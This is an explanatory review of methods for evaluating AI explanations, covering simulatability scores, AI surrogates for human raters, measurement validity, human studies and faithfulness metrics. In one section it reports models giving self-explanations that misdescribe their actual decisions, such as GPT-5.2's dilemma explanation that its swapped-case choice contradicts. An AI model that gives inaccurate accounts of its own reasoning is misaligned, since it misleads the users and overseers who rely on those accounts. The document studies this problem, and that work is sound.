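
| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations | 70 | 90 |
| Correct with explanations | 79 | 93 |
| Gain | 9 | 3 |
| Largest possible gain | 30 | 10 |
| NSG | 30% | 30% |

An NSG of 0 means the explanations gave no benefit, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse. Model B is easier to predict, so its explanations can add fewer correct predictions. Its NSG is also less stable, because one extra correct prediction would raise it by 10 percentage points but would raise model A's by only about 3.

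The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as predictors, four of which were also among the 18 tested, and the researchers averaged their results. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. The Gemma model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 81%.

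Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The rate was around 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the large commercial ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a self-driving car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

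That explanation clearly misdescribed how the model chose, but the label "highly misleading" is too strong for some of the other cases. A case can meet the definition even if no predictor would have been right without the explanation. Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again, which no explanation of a single answer could predict. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of only 78%, but Qwen3-32B's actual score was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

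A high NSG may not show that a model has described its own reasoning. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. NSG fell in all five families, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other families still provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of the score seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer.

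Part of the benefit came from reducing the predictors' tendency to forecast changes that did not occur. When the altered question did not change the model's answer, predictors forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. A loan officer who already expects small differences between applicants not to matter would gain less from the same explanations.

### Choosing the test questions

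The score depends heavily on how researchers choose the altered questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, NSG averaged 43% on a diabetes data set and 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from one Gemma model scored −30%. An overall figure therefore depends partly on which data sets the researchers included and on their decision to weight each equally.

The results also depend on how much the altered question differs from the original. The main test used records that differed in one or two features. When the researchers allowed up to three and then five differences for one model, its NSG fell, because an explanation of one decision gives less guidance about a very different case. Predicting answers to distant questions can also require information that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explain this by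 comparing their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

Changing a single feature of a case keeps the questions similar but can produce impossible cases. One earlier method turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. To avoid this, the researchers selected pairs of real records and included cases with both outcomes. A bank could do the same by comparing the refused applicant with real applicants who differ from her in one or two facts. If it compared her only with people who had different incomes, an explanation that mentioned income but concealed the effect of her postcode could get an excellent score.

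Real records are not available for every kind of question, so when the researchers also tested questions about social stereotypes, they had a language model write the alterations. Qwen3-32B scored 9% and Gemma 3 27B scored 3%, compared with about 35% for each in the main test. Both the subject and the method changed, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

### People and model judges on the same questions

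*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) allows a direct comparison between human and AI readers. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth based four kinds of follow-up question on Grice's maxims of conversation. These questions add context, replace a word with a related one, change the strength of a word such as "all" ("Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"), or reverse an assumption. Hong and Roth compared them with follow-up questions that language models had written freely.

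The 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on 50 original questions, first without explanations and then with them. Two AI judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, did the same task. The last two columns show how often GPT-3.5 Turbo and the volunteers made the same prediction.

| Follow-up question | People correct without explanation | People correct with explanation | Agreement without | Agreement with |
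|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds context | 76% | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| Replaces a word | 76% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Changes the strength of a word | 82% | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 61% | 56% |

Explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each type, this gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and some of it might come from having a second attempt. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that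 did not determine the model's answer.

The AI judges appeared to gain far more than people did, about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose. In one typical condition, the stronger judge answered 59% of the questions without explanations and 80% with them. Its score rose from 49% to 69%, mainly because it answered more often. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 83% to 87%. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, it would have scored about 69% and 79%, which halves the gain. A few rows in the results must contain errors, because the judge's score is higher than the share of questions it answered.

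The weaker judge agreed with people on 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them, where chance agreement would be 50%. The stronger judge averaged 57% in both conditions, so greater ability did not bring it closer to people. Agreement was highest on questions with added context and lowest on those with reversed assumptions. Across the seven question types, agreement closely followed people's accuracy, as we would expect if the judge was usually right and disagreed with people mainly when people were wrong.

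An agreement rate of 60% is too low for a judge to replace an individual volunteer. But a judge could disagree with people about many questions and still reach the same conclusion about which explanation method is best, which is usually what developers need to know.

### Repeating human experiments with AI participants

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley adapted five earlier experiments on people and ran them with 14 language models in place of human participants. They then compared how people and models ranked the explanations, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

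| Task | What the experiment compared | Average correlation | Models clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule | 3 conditions | 0.71 | 11 of 14 |
| Predict income with an AI's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 8 of 14 |
| Say how likely one is to see a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 | 13 of 14 |
| Improve a diabetes classifier | 3 conditions | 0.57 | 5 of 14 |
| Say whether one would follow a plan to get a loan | Easier and harder plans | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

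All 14 models had a positive average correlation over the five tasks, which is encouraging, but several of the correlations are easier to achieve than they look. In a task with only three conditions, a random order has a positive correlation half the time and matches the human order perfectly one time in six. The loan task checked only whether models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes. It did not compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

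Kenny and colleagues also treat the human rankings as certain. The rule-learning task came from the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people did slightly better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. A surrogate that ranked causal explanations first might therefore have been right about people in general.

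A surrogate can rank explanations correctly even if all its scores are wrong. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ be the amounts by which the surrogate's averages differ from them. The surrogate is certain to preserve the order if

|*ε*₁ − *ε*₂| < |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|

The difference between the surrogate's two errors must be smaller than the gap between people's scores. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two faulty thermometers, which can still show the warmer of two rooms if they are wrong by similar amounts.

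In the drink-driving experiment, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations, a gap of 2.2 points. Suppose an AI model used in place of participants scores 10 points higher than people with counterfactuals and 9 points higher with causal explanations. Its averages are 73.6% and 70.4%, so counterfactuals still rank first. If it instead scores 13 points higher than people with causal explanations, its average for them is 74.4%, and the ranking reverses. The ranking is sure to be preserved if the model's two errors differ by less than the 2.2-point gap, but this condition is not necessary, because a larger difference that favours counterfactuals also preserves it.

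A developer without human results cannot know how large the gap between people's scores would be. Kenny and colleagues advise using surrogates to compare very different kinds of explanation, where large gaps are more likely. Their data partly support this advice. Over 26 comparisons, more of the models reproduced the human order when the gap between people's scores was larger (a correlation of 0.54). However, many of these comparisons shared conditions, so they provide less evidence than 26 separate experiments would.

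Developers also cannot solve the problem by collecting more responses. With 100 responses per explanation, a surrogate's ranking matched its own full results on about 93% of comparisons, and with 300 on about 97%. More responses reduce random noise, but a surrogate with a consistent bias will give the same wrong ranking more reliably.

### Where the surrogates did worst

The classifier task was the least successful of the four that ranked explanations. In the original experiment, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes model by changing its training data. Those who saw information about both the data and the model did better than those who saw information about only one. Each surrogate had five attempts per run and usually 100 runs per condition. The correlation with the human ranking was positive for 12 of the 14 models, but clearly above zero for only five. It was −0.5 for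 both Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus.

Kenny and colleagues suggest that the result was weak because the human gaps were too small and the explanations overlapped. They also had an AI model review 420 of the surrogates' fourth attempts. The model flagged 21% for contradicting the supplied figures or rules and 16% for misusing the results of earlier attempts. These mistakes had little relation to whether an attempt succeeded, so they don't explain the weak result.

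The scoring may be a better explanation. The researchers measured accuracy on 116 patients and kept the best of the five attempts. One extra correct diagnosis changes the score by 0.86 percentage points, and nearly half of the new best results in the review were improvements of exactly that size. The highest of five such scores depends partly on luck, which could easily hide small differences between explanations.

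### Information that people cannot use

The main objection to both roles is that a language model may extract information from an explanation that a person cannot use. Suppose the bank gives its officers forty attribution scores for each application. A language model can compare all forty, but a busy officer may look at three. People also skip explanations altogether, whereas a language model takes in the whole prompt every time. Spillner and colleagues found that most participants missed an instruction hidden in the text.

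Memory makes the difference larger, because Warren and colleagues' participants had to remember what they had learned when they reached the test, while in Kenny and colleagues' version the examples and explanations were still in the prompt when the model answered each question. The counterfactuals also added five labelled examples to the prompt. The models' success shows that the text contained useful information, but not that a person would have remembered it.

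The extreme case is a printout of all the numbers inside a model, which is faithful but unreadable. Chen and colleagues reply that people remain the standard and an AI reader is acceptable only where it agrees with human readers. The rule is sound, but it requires new human data for each task, as their two kappa values show.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines a faithful explanation as one that helps "an observer" predict the model's behavior, and the observer need not be human. On this definition, an observer who extracts more information from the explanation makes the test better. The five predictors ranked the 18 models fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the results do not depend on the quirks of one predictor, though people might rank the models differently.

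One result from the same research weakens the objection a little. The predictors did better with the short explanations that models wrote for users (135 words on average) than with the models' reasoning traces (722 words on average). AI readers, like human readers, apparently benefit from explanations limited to the important points.

Kenny and colleagues reply that they compare only rankings and do not intend surrogates to replace people. They recommend using surrogates alongside existing metrics and optionally testing the most promising explanations on people. They also looked for signs that models and people rate loan plans for similar reasons. Ten of the 14 models were clearly more willing to make a change when they described it as easy, and comments from human participants had shown the same pattern. They accept that this does not prove the models think as people do.

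The objection is therefore weak when researchers want to know how much an explanation reveals about a model, but strong when they want to know whether the explanation will help a loan officer. It becomes more serious if developers train models to raise the score, which Chen and colleagues and the NSG paper both suggest as a possibility. Training could favour patterns of wording that an AI predictor can use but a person would never notice, so the score would rise without the explanations becoming more useful to people. Developers could check for this by having people make some of the predictions before and after training.

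AI companies have released newer models since these tests. The newest models in the NSG study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kenny and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus as surrogates, but used the newer GPT-6 Astra only to label responses. Newer models will probably be better predictors, but they may not be better surrogates. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation with the human results (0.88), compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.76) had a higher correlation than Claude 4.6 Sonnet (0.60). The margins of error were wide, so the order is uncertain, but a bank that upgrades its surrogate would have to compare it with real loan officers again.

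## How to test whether a metric measures what it claims

A bank that checks an AI surrogate's answers against those of its loan officers is testing a measuring instrument before relying on it. Social scientists have long had to test their measures of concepts such as ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and which people define in different ways. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts their methods to AI. The paper's examples concern what AI systems do, not explanations of those systems, but the procedure suits any score that stands for an abstract quality.

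### Four levels between an idea and a number

The framework comes from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels.

- The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by a term. A "good explanation" of a refused loan could be one that is true of the model, easy to read or useful to the applicant.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. It also specifies which observable signs count and how they combine.
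- The *instruments* are the procedures that produce numbers, such as a program, a questionnaire or instructions for raters.
- The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two popular tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze made a similar jump when they measured how "social" an explanation is by counting greetings.

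Writing the definition down lets applicants and lawyers help decide whether it is the right one without reading any code, while programmers separately check whether the instrument follows it. In a shorter 2024 version of the paper, Wallach and colleagues quote Adcock and Collier's warning that testing validity against a concept with several meanings may give a different answer for each meaning. Sparsity, for instance, may be valid as a count of changes but not as a measure of effort.

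### Leaving something out and letting something in

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick describes two ways a test score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the score. For example, a history exam with difficult wording gives poor readers marks that are too low, and a reading test gives marks that are too high to pupils who already know the passage. Messick thought both problems affect every test to some degree.

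*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of AI assistance that raises people's scores through fluent or lengthy writing without making them more capable. Fluency can also raise an explanation's score, but whether that is a fault depends on how the quality being measured is defined. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader ability that American maths teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, clear wording doesn't affect whether a refusal letter is faithful to the bank's model, but it helps determine whether the applicant can use the letter.

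Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. A questionnaire that works for loan officers may not work for the applicants they refuse, so a bank needs separate evidence for each group.

### Is the effort worthwhile?

Wallach and colleagues answer six objections that they have heard from AI researchers.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Existing evaluations more or less work, and everyone uses them | That is no longer enough, because people now use the systems in so many real settings |
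| I already think about my assumptions | Then the framework adds little work, and a written definition lets others check it |
| I already compare my scores with a labelled data set | That covers only one narrow kind of validity |
| Evaluating AI isn't social science | The systems do human tasks, so what we want to measure involves people and society |
| I have no time, money or desire to consult social scientists | Nobody has to, but it is wise when the stakes are high |
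| Persuading the field to change will take a lot of work | True, but so would any other improvement |

The reply about labelled data is especially strong for explanations, since researchers usually have no correct explanation to use as a label. The reply about existing evaluations is weaker because it shows that the field has a problem, but not that teams who follow the framework make better decisions.

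A fair objection is that a developer who wants to compare two drafts of an explanation method this week can't run seven studies first. Wallach and colleagues accept that there is no definite answer to how much evidence is enough, but they ask for more evidence when more depends on the score. They also warn that the framework is "not a panacea" and expect it to reveal shortcomings more often than it fixes them.

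### Defining a metric for refusal letters

Suppose the bank wants to score its refusal letters on whether they cite only the causes that matter. The phrase sounds precise, but a cause could "matter" because it moved the model's estimate, because it tipped the decision, or because the applicant can do something about it. The bank chooses the effect on the estimate and writes this definition:

*A cited fact matters if hiding it changes the estimated risk by at least five percentage points. The score is the number of cited facts that matter divided by the number cited.*

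A program hides a fact by replacing it with values from other applicants' records. Hiding our applicant's income lowers her estimated risk by 32 points and hiding the size of her loan lowers it by 30, but hiding her age changes nothing. A letter that cites all three facts therefore scores 67%.

Next, the bank asks loan officers, a lawyer and some rejected applicants to review the definition. If the definition looks reasonable to them, it has *face validity*. *Content validity* requires a closer check that the definition covers the important parts of the concept and that the instrument follows the definition. Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled reviewers pointing out that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning, which the designers of a measure of demeaning language had overlooked.

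A refused applicant might notice a similar gap here. A letter could leave out the main reason and still score 100% if everything it cited mattered. The word "only" permits this, but the bank could not advertise the score as proof that its letters give the right reasons. A loan officer might point out that the model receives both monthly and yearly income, so the program has to hide both at once. A programmer should also check the code for mistakes, such as a cited fact that is never counted.

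### Scoring the same letters twice

The program can do the division reliably, but someone has to decide which facts a letter cites. "A short financial track record" might refer to the applicant's age, time in her job or credit history. Suppose two employees read the same 100 phrases and mark whether each one names a fact that the model receives. They both answer yes for 70 phrases and no for 10, and they disagree about the other 20. Each answers yes 80 times in total.

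Agreement on 80% of phrases sounds high. But two people who answered yes 80% of the time at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement for evaluations of AI agents: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score decides whether a company may release or use a system. The figures are for Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Cohen's kappa but also works when ratings are missing or the number of raters changes. Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two people rate every item. The cut-offs are partly a matter of judgement, but 0.375 would fail all of them, so the bank needs clearer instructions for its raters.

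Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban selected the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may differ in the wider field.

Good agreement between the employees would not make the score valid. If both take "a short financial track record" to mean age, they will agree, but both may be wrong. The bank should also rerun the program with replacement values from different applicants. If the same letter scores 50% on one run and 100% on another, the score depends too much on the replacement values.

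### Comparing the score with other measures

To test *convergent validity*, the bank could give readers the letters and measure how well they predict the model's output for slightly altered applications. Letters with higher scores should usually lead to better predictions. To test *discriminant validity*, it could compare the scores with the length of the letters and with readers' ratings of the writing. The scores should be largely unrelated to both.

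*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind between a new metric and five established ones. The new metric uses an explanation to build a predictor, then tests that predictor on new data. The researchers compared how the metrics ranked four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of data set, model and division of the data. The new metric's rankings had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with those from infidelity, two of the established metrics. These moderate figures suggest that the new metric measures something related to what the older ones measure but not identical, whereas correlations near 1 would have suggested that it was redundant.

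The most worrying result for the bank's metric would be a strong correlation with the number of facts cited, because a letter that cites one fact has to be right only about that fact to score 100%, while a letter that cites eight has to be right about all of them. The bank could compare only letters that cite three facts and check whether higher scores still correlate with better predictions.

It could also check whether something that should be true by design is true, which Wallach and colleagues call testing *hypothesis validity*. For example, if an employee adds the applicant's age to fifty good letters, all fifty scores should fall.

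### Empty letters and easy tricks

As a control, the bank should score a placebic letter, such as "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." This letter cites no facts from the application, so the formula divides zero by zero. A program that gave a perfect score whenever it found no errors would rank this letter above most honest ones.

A letter that says "We refused your application because your estimated risk was too high" is harder to catch, because a rater might count the estimated risk as a fact, and changing it would change the decision. The bank therefore needs two more rules: only facts on the application count, and a letter that cites none of them scores zero.

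Testers should also try to get a high score on the metric without explaining anything well. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, discuss a similar problem in tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, where a candidate can paste the question into the assistant and submit its answer. They recommend measuring how often such shortcuts succeed before using a question, and basing that rate on the most effective low-effort strategy rather than the most obvious one.

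Without looking at individual applications, the bank may score best by telling every refused applicant "Your income was too low." Suppose hiding income moves the estimate by at least five points for 88 of every 100 refused applicants. Giving everyone that explanation would then average 88%. A new explanation method that averages 92% gains only 4 of the 12 points available above that level, or 33% if the bank calculates the gain as Normalized Simulatability Gain does. Reporting only the 92% would make the method look much better than it is. The bank would also have to recalculate the 88% whenever it changed its lending model.

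### Predicting what applicants do

*Predictive validity* is the extent to which a metric predicts outcomes outside its own definition. The bank could recruit volunteers, give each an old application and a letter, and ask what single change they would make before applying again. It could then rerun the model to see whether that change would have got the loan approved. Volunteers are better than real applicants because the test requires some bad letters.

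The bank should assign good and bad letters at random. Otherwise, simple applications might produce both high-scoring letters and easy choices, so the score would seem to predict success even if the letters made no difference. If people with high-scoring letters do no better, the metric may still measure what it is defined to measure, but the bank has little reason to spend money on raising the score.

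Wallach and colleagues' last kind of evidence, *consequential validity*, concerns the effects of using a metric. Messick preferred to treat these effects as part of construct validity, and distinguished harm caused by a flaw in a measure from unwelcome results of an accurate one. If employees stop mentioning true causes because those causes moved the estimate by only four points, the metric is at fault. But if the bank receives complaints because an accurate letter reveals that the model uses postcodes, the problem is the lending policy.

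### An experiment with four levels of correctness

Developers who use a faithfulness score usually assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better. Gregor Baer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They recruited 200 people with university degrees and showed them curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A small peak or valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size, determined each curve's class. A heat map highlighted part of the curve as important to the AI's classification.

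The heat map looked much the same for every group, but its position varied. For one group, it was centred on the peak or valley. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped with the true one. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves, seeing the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

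| Overlap with the true region | People | Average accuracy | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 85% it was 6.6 percentage points lower than at 100%, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so Baer and colleagues could not show that accuracy had fallen. They also could not rule out a drop of ten points or more (at least two extra mistakes in 20), the threshold they had set before the experiment.

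Baer and colleagues have weak evidence for their suggestion that further errors make little difference below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. The steps from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. At 70%, people's accuracy was only 4.4 points above chance, so it had almost no room to fall further. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same results.

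The averages also hide a split among people who saw fully correct heat maps. Some were right nearly every time, while others did no better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heat maps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 23 people had predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Only 12 of them described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

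Some of the nine may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Others may have learned a shortcut that worked on these curves. One written answer per person is not enough to tell these cases apart. The opposite mismatch also appears in the results at 85%, where nine of the 17 people who described the right rule scored below 80%. Prediction and description therefore seem to measure partly different things, and using only one would miss part of what we mean by understanding.

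Participants also rated the explanations on five statements from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24). With fully correct heat maps, the correlations with accuracy rose to between 0.28 and 0.43, but in the other groups most were close to zero. Even at 55% overlap, where people were almost guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap.

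If the pattern holds elsewhere, ratings are most informative when the explanations are already correct, which is when developers need them least. But Baer and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and correlations from groups of about 50 people are imprecise.

The AI in this experiment did not exist. The researchers invented the rule, generated the curves to fit it and drew the heat maps themselves, so they could measure exactly how correct each explanation was, which researchers can almost never do. But this also meant that the imaginary AI was always right, so a correct heat map was correct about both the AI and the task. A real model can use a bad rule, and a faithful explanation of it might then confuse people who know the subject.

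Real explanation methods also make mistakes other than pointing slightly to the left or right. A developer whose method scores 85% on a deletion test can't use the table to forecast how well people will predict the model, because the deletion test measures something else. No group went without heat maps, so we also can't tell whether the worst maps misled people or just failed to help.

### Seven scores and 167 raters

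Liedeker and colleagues compared metric scores with people's ratings. They generated counterfactual explanations for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's level of obesity, and predicted heart disease. They chose 85 explanations with a wide range of scores on seven metrics, including sparsity and proximity. Then 167 people each rated 12 of them, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

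The ratings covered accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but statistically these five qualities behaved almost like one. A single component accounted for 74.1% of the variation, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.88. Even the accuracy question, which asked whether the *model's* answer was right, followed the same pattern as the questions about the explanation. This looks like the general impression that Naveed and colleagues found in ratings of explanations for fake reviews. Liedeker and colleagues sensibly averaged the five ratings into one score.

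Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a significant correlation with this average (0.31). It measures how much closer the altered case is to known examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The correlations for the other six metrics were all below 0.1 in size. But results differed between the data sets, and pooling data sets with opposite patterns can hide a real relationship. For mushrooms, several metrics, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations of between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

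With only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study had a good chance of detecting correlations of 0.5 or more but could easily miss smaller ones. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably argue that a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human ratings, so the study was large enough for its main question. The results still cannot show that the metrics are unrelated to what people think, because the study could have missed weaker correlations and the raters disagreed a lot, which lowers any correlation. But the team also calculated 126 correlations within the data sets (seven metrics, six ratings and three data sets), and about six of those would be significant by chance.

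The direction of the correlations is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a lower number was a better rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the scale first, and they do not mention doing so. The published averages are about 2.1 overall and 1.9 for understandability, which would mean that people found the explanations fairly good on the original scale, but that most people found them hard to understand on a reversed one. If the correlations used the original scale, people preferred *more* changes to the mushrooms. The pattern differs between data sets whichever scale was used.

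The team also tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. Most of the predictions were worse than always guessing the average rating. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the example they describe in detail, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. Any method would have difficulty learning from seven metrics with only 25 explanations, so this is weak evidence that no good combination exists. But it still gives reason to doubt that seven scores reported side by side together cover what people care about.

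### Whether faithfulness scores agree

If several metrics all measure faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in a similar order. Early studies found that they often did not. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for heat maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they found the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another, and that some results depended heavily on settings the metrics' inventors had not documented. Liedeker and colleagues cite M4, a 2023 benchmark, as evidence of similar contradictions.

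A larger comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026), gives more mixed results. It applied 13 explanation methods to four models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts, using eight data sets and 17 metrics, more than half of which concern faithfulness.

| Faithfulness metrics | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|
| Two based on deletion curves, Faithfulness Estimation, Faithfulness Correlation and Sufficiency | Strong among these five |
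| Sensitivity-N | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Weak, and only with Faithfulness Estimation |
| Monotonicity and Infidelity | None |

Two of the metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, failed because they did not separate good methods from bad ones and so could not agree with any other measure. Monotonicity gives a method 1 if the model's output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed or restored, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to produce a 0, so nearly every method got 0 most of the time. Infidelity gave nearly all the methods almost identical scores.

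Infidelity did agree moderately with the new metric in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. The two studies used different versions and settings, so their results don't contradict each other, but they illustrate Messick's point that a score must be validated again in each setting.

The other five metrics agree strongly, but this may be because they share a procedure rather than because they measure the same quality. All five hide parts of the document and measure how the model's output changes, using the same replacement values and the same grouping of words and image patches. If the replacement values themselves distorted the model's output, all five metrics would be wrong.

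The explanation methods used those replacement values too. The study ranked Occlusion, which hides parts of the document and records how the output changes, as the most faithful method. It may really be the best, but it also closely resembles the test, which could have raised its score.

Saifullah and colleagues also found that the three methods with the best overall results often gave different explanations of the same model. On one set of scanned documents, up to 80% of the features ranked most important by one of these methods, which uses the model's attention, came from the page image, while another, Integrated Gradients, gave the most weight to the text. Anyone who wants to know what the model relies on still has to choose between them.

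*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several different metrics and any disagreements between them. This helps only if the metrics differ in substance. Five versions of a deletion test add little to one. A test on a model whose rule the researchers built themselves would add a lot, because it does not depend on the values used to replace deleted features.

### When two measures disagree

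Suppose another applicant has a low income and a missed payment and wants a large loan, and the model estimates her risk at 72%. One letter cites her income and another cites the missed payment. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the estimate falls when the program hides the cited fact, and a larger fall is better. *Sufficiency* measures how far the estimate falls when the program hides everything else, and a smaller fall is better.

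| Letter cites | Estimate without that fact | Estimate with only that fact | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 62% | 50% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Missed payment | 52% | 30% | 20 points | 42 points |

The letter about the missed payment scores better on comprehensiveness, and the letter about income scores better on sufficiency. More data will not show which letter is better, because both calculations are correct. The model does not reach 72% without the missed payment, but income alone gets it closer to 72% than the missed payment alone does.

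Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, consider three possible reasons why the criteria disagree: researchers might hold rival theories of what faithfulness is, share a theory but make it precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second reason. For example, an explanation that cites income could mean that the model needed this fact to produce its output or that the fact was enough to produce it, and the general requirement that explanations be accurate does not specify which.

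To support this, they rewrite eight metrics in a common form and find that all eight score an explanation using the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. The metrics share this standard partly because the rules of the comparison admit only metrics that use those outputs. The view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal steps is a rival theory, and the comparison leaves out metrics based on it. The table does make the argument convincing for the metrics that are included.

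Developers should therefore choose the standard by what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the letters US lenders send when they turn down an applicant, which must state the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, and forbids leaving out any principal reason. The requirement is mainly meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

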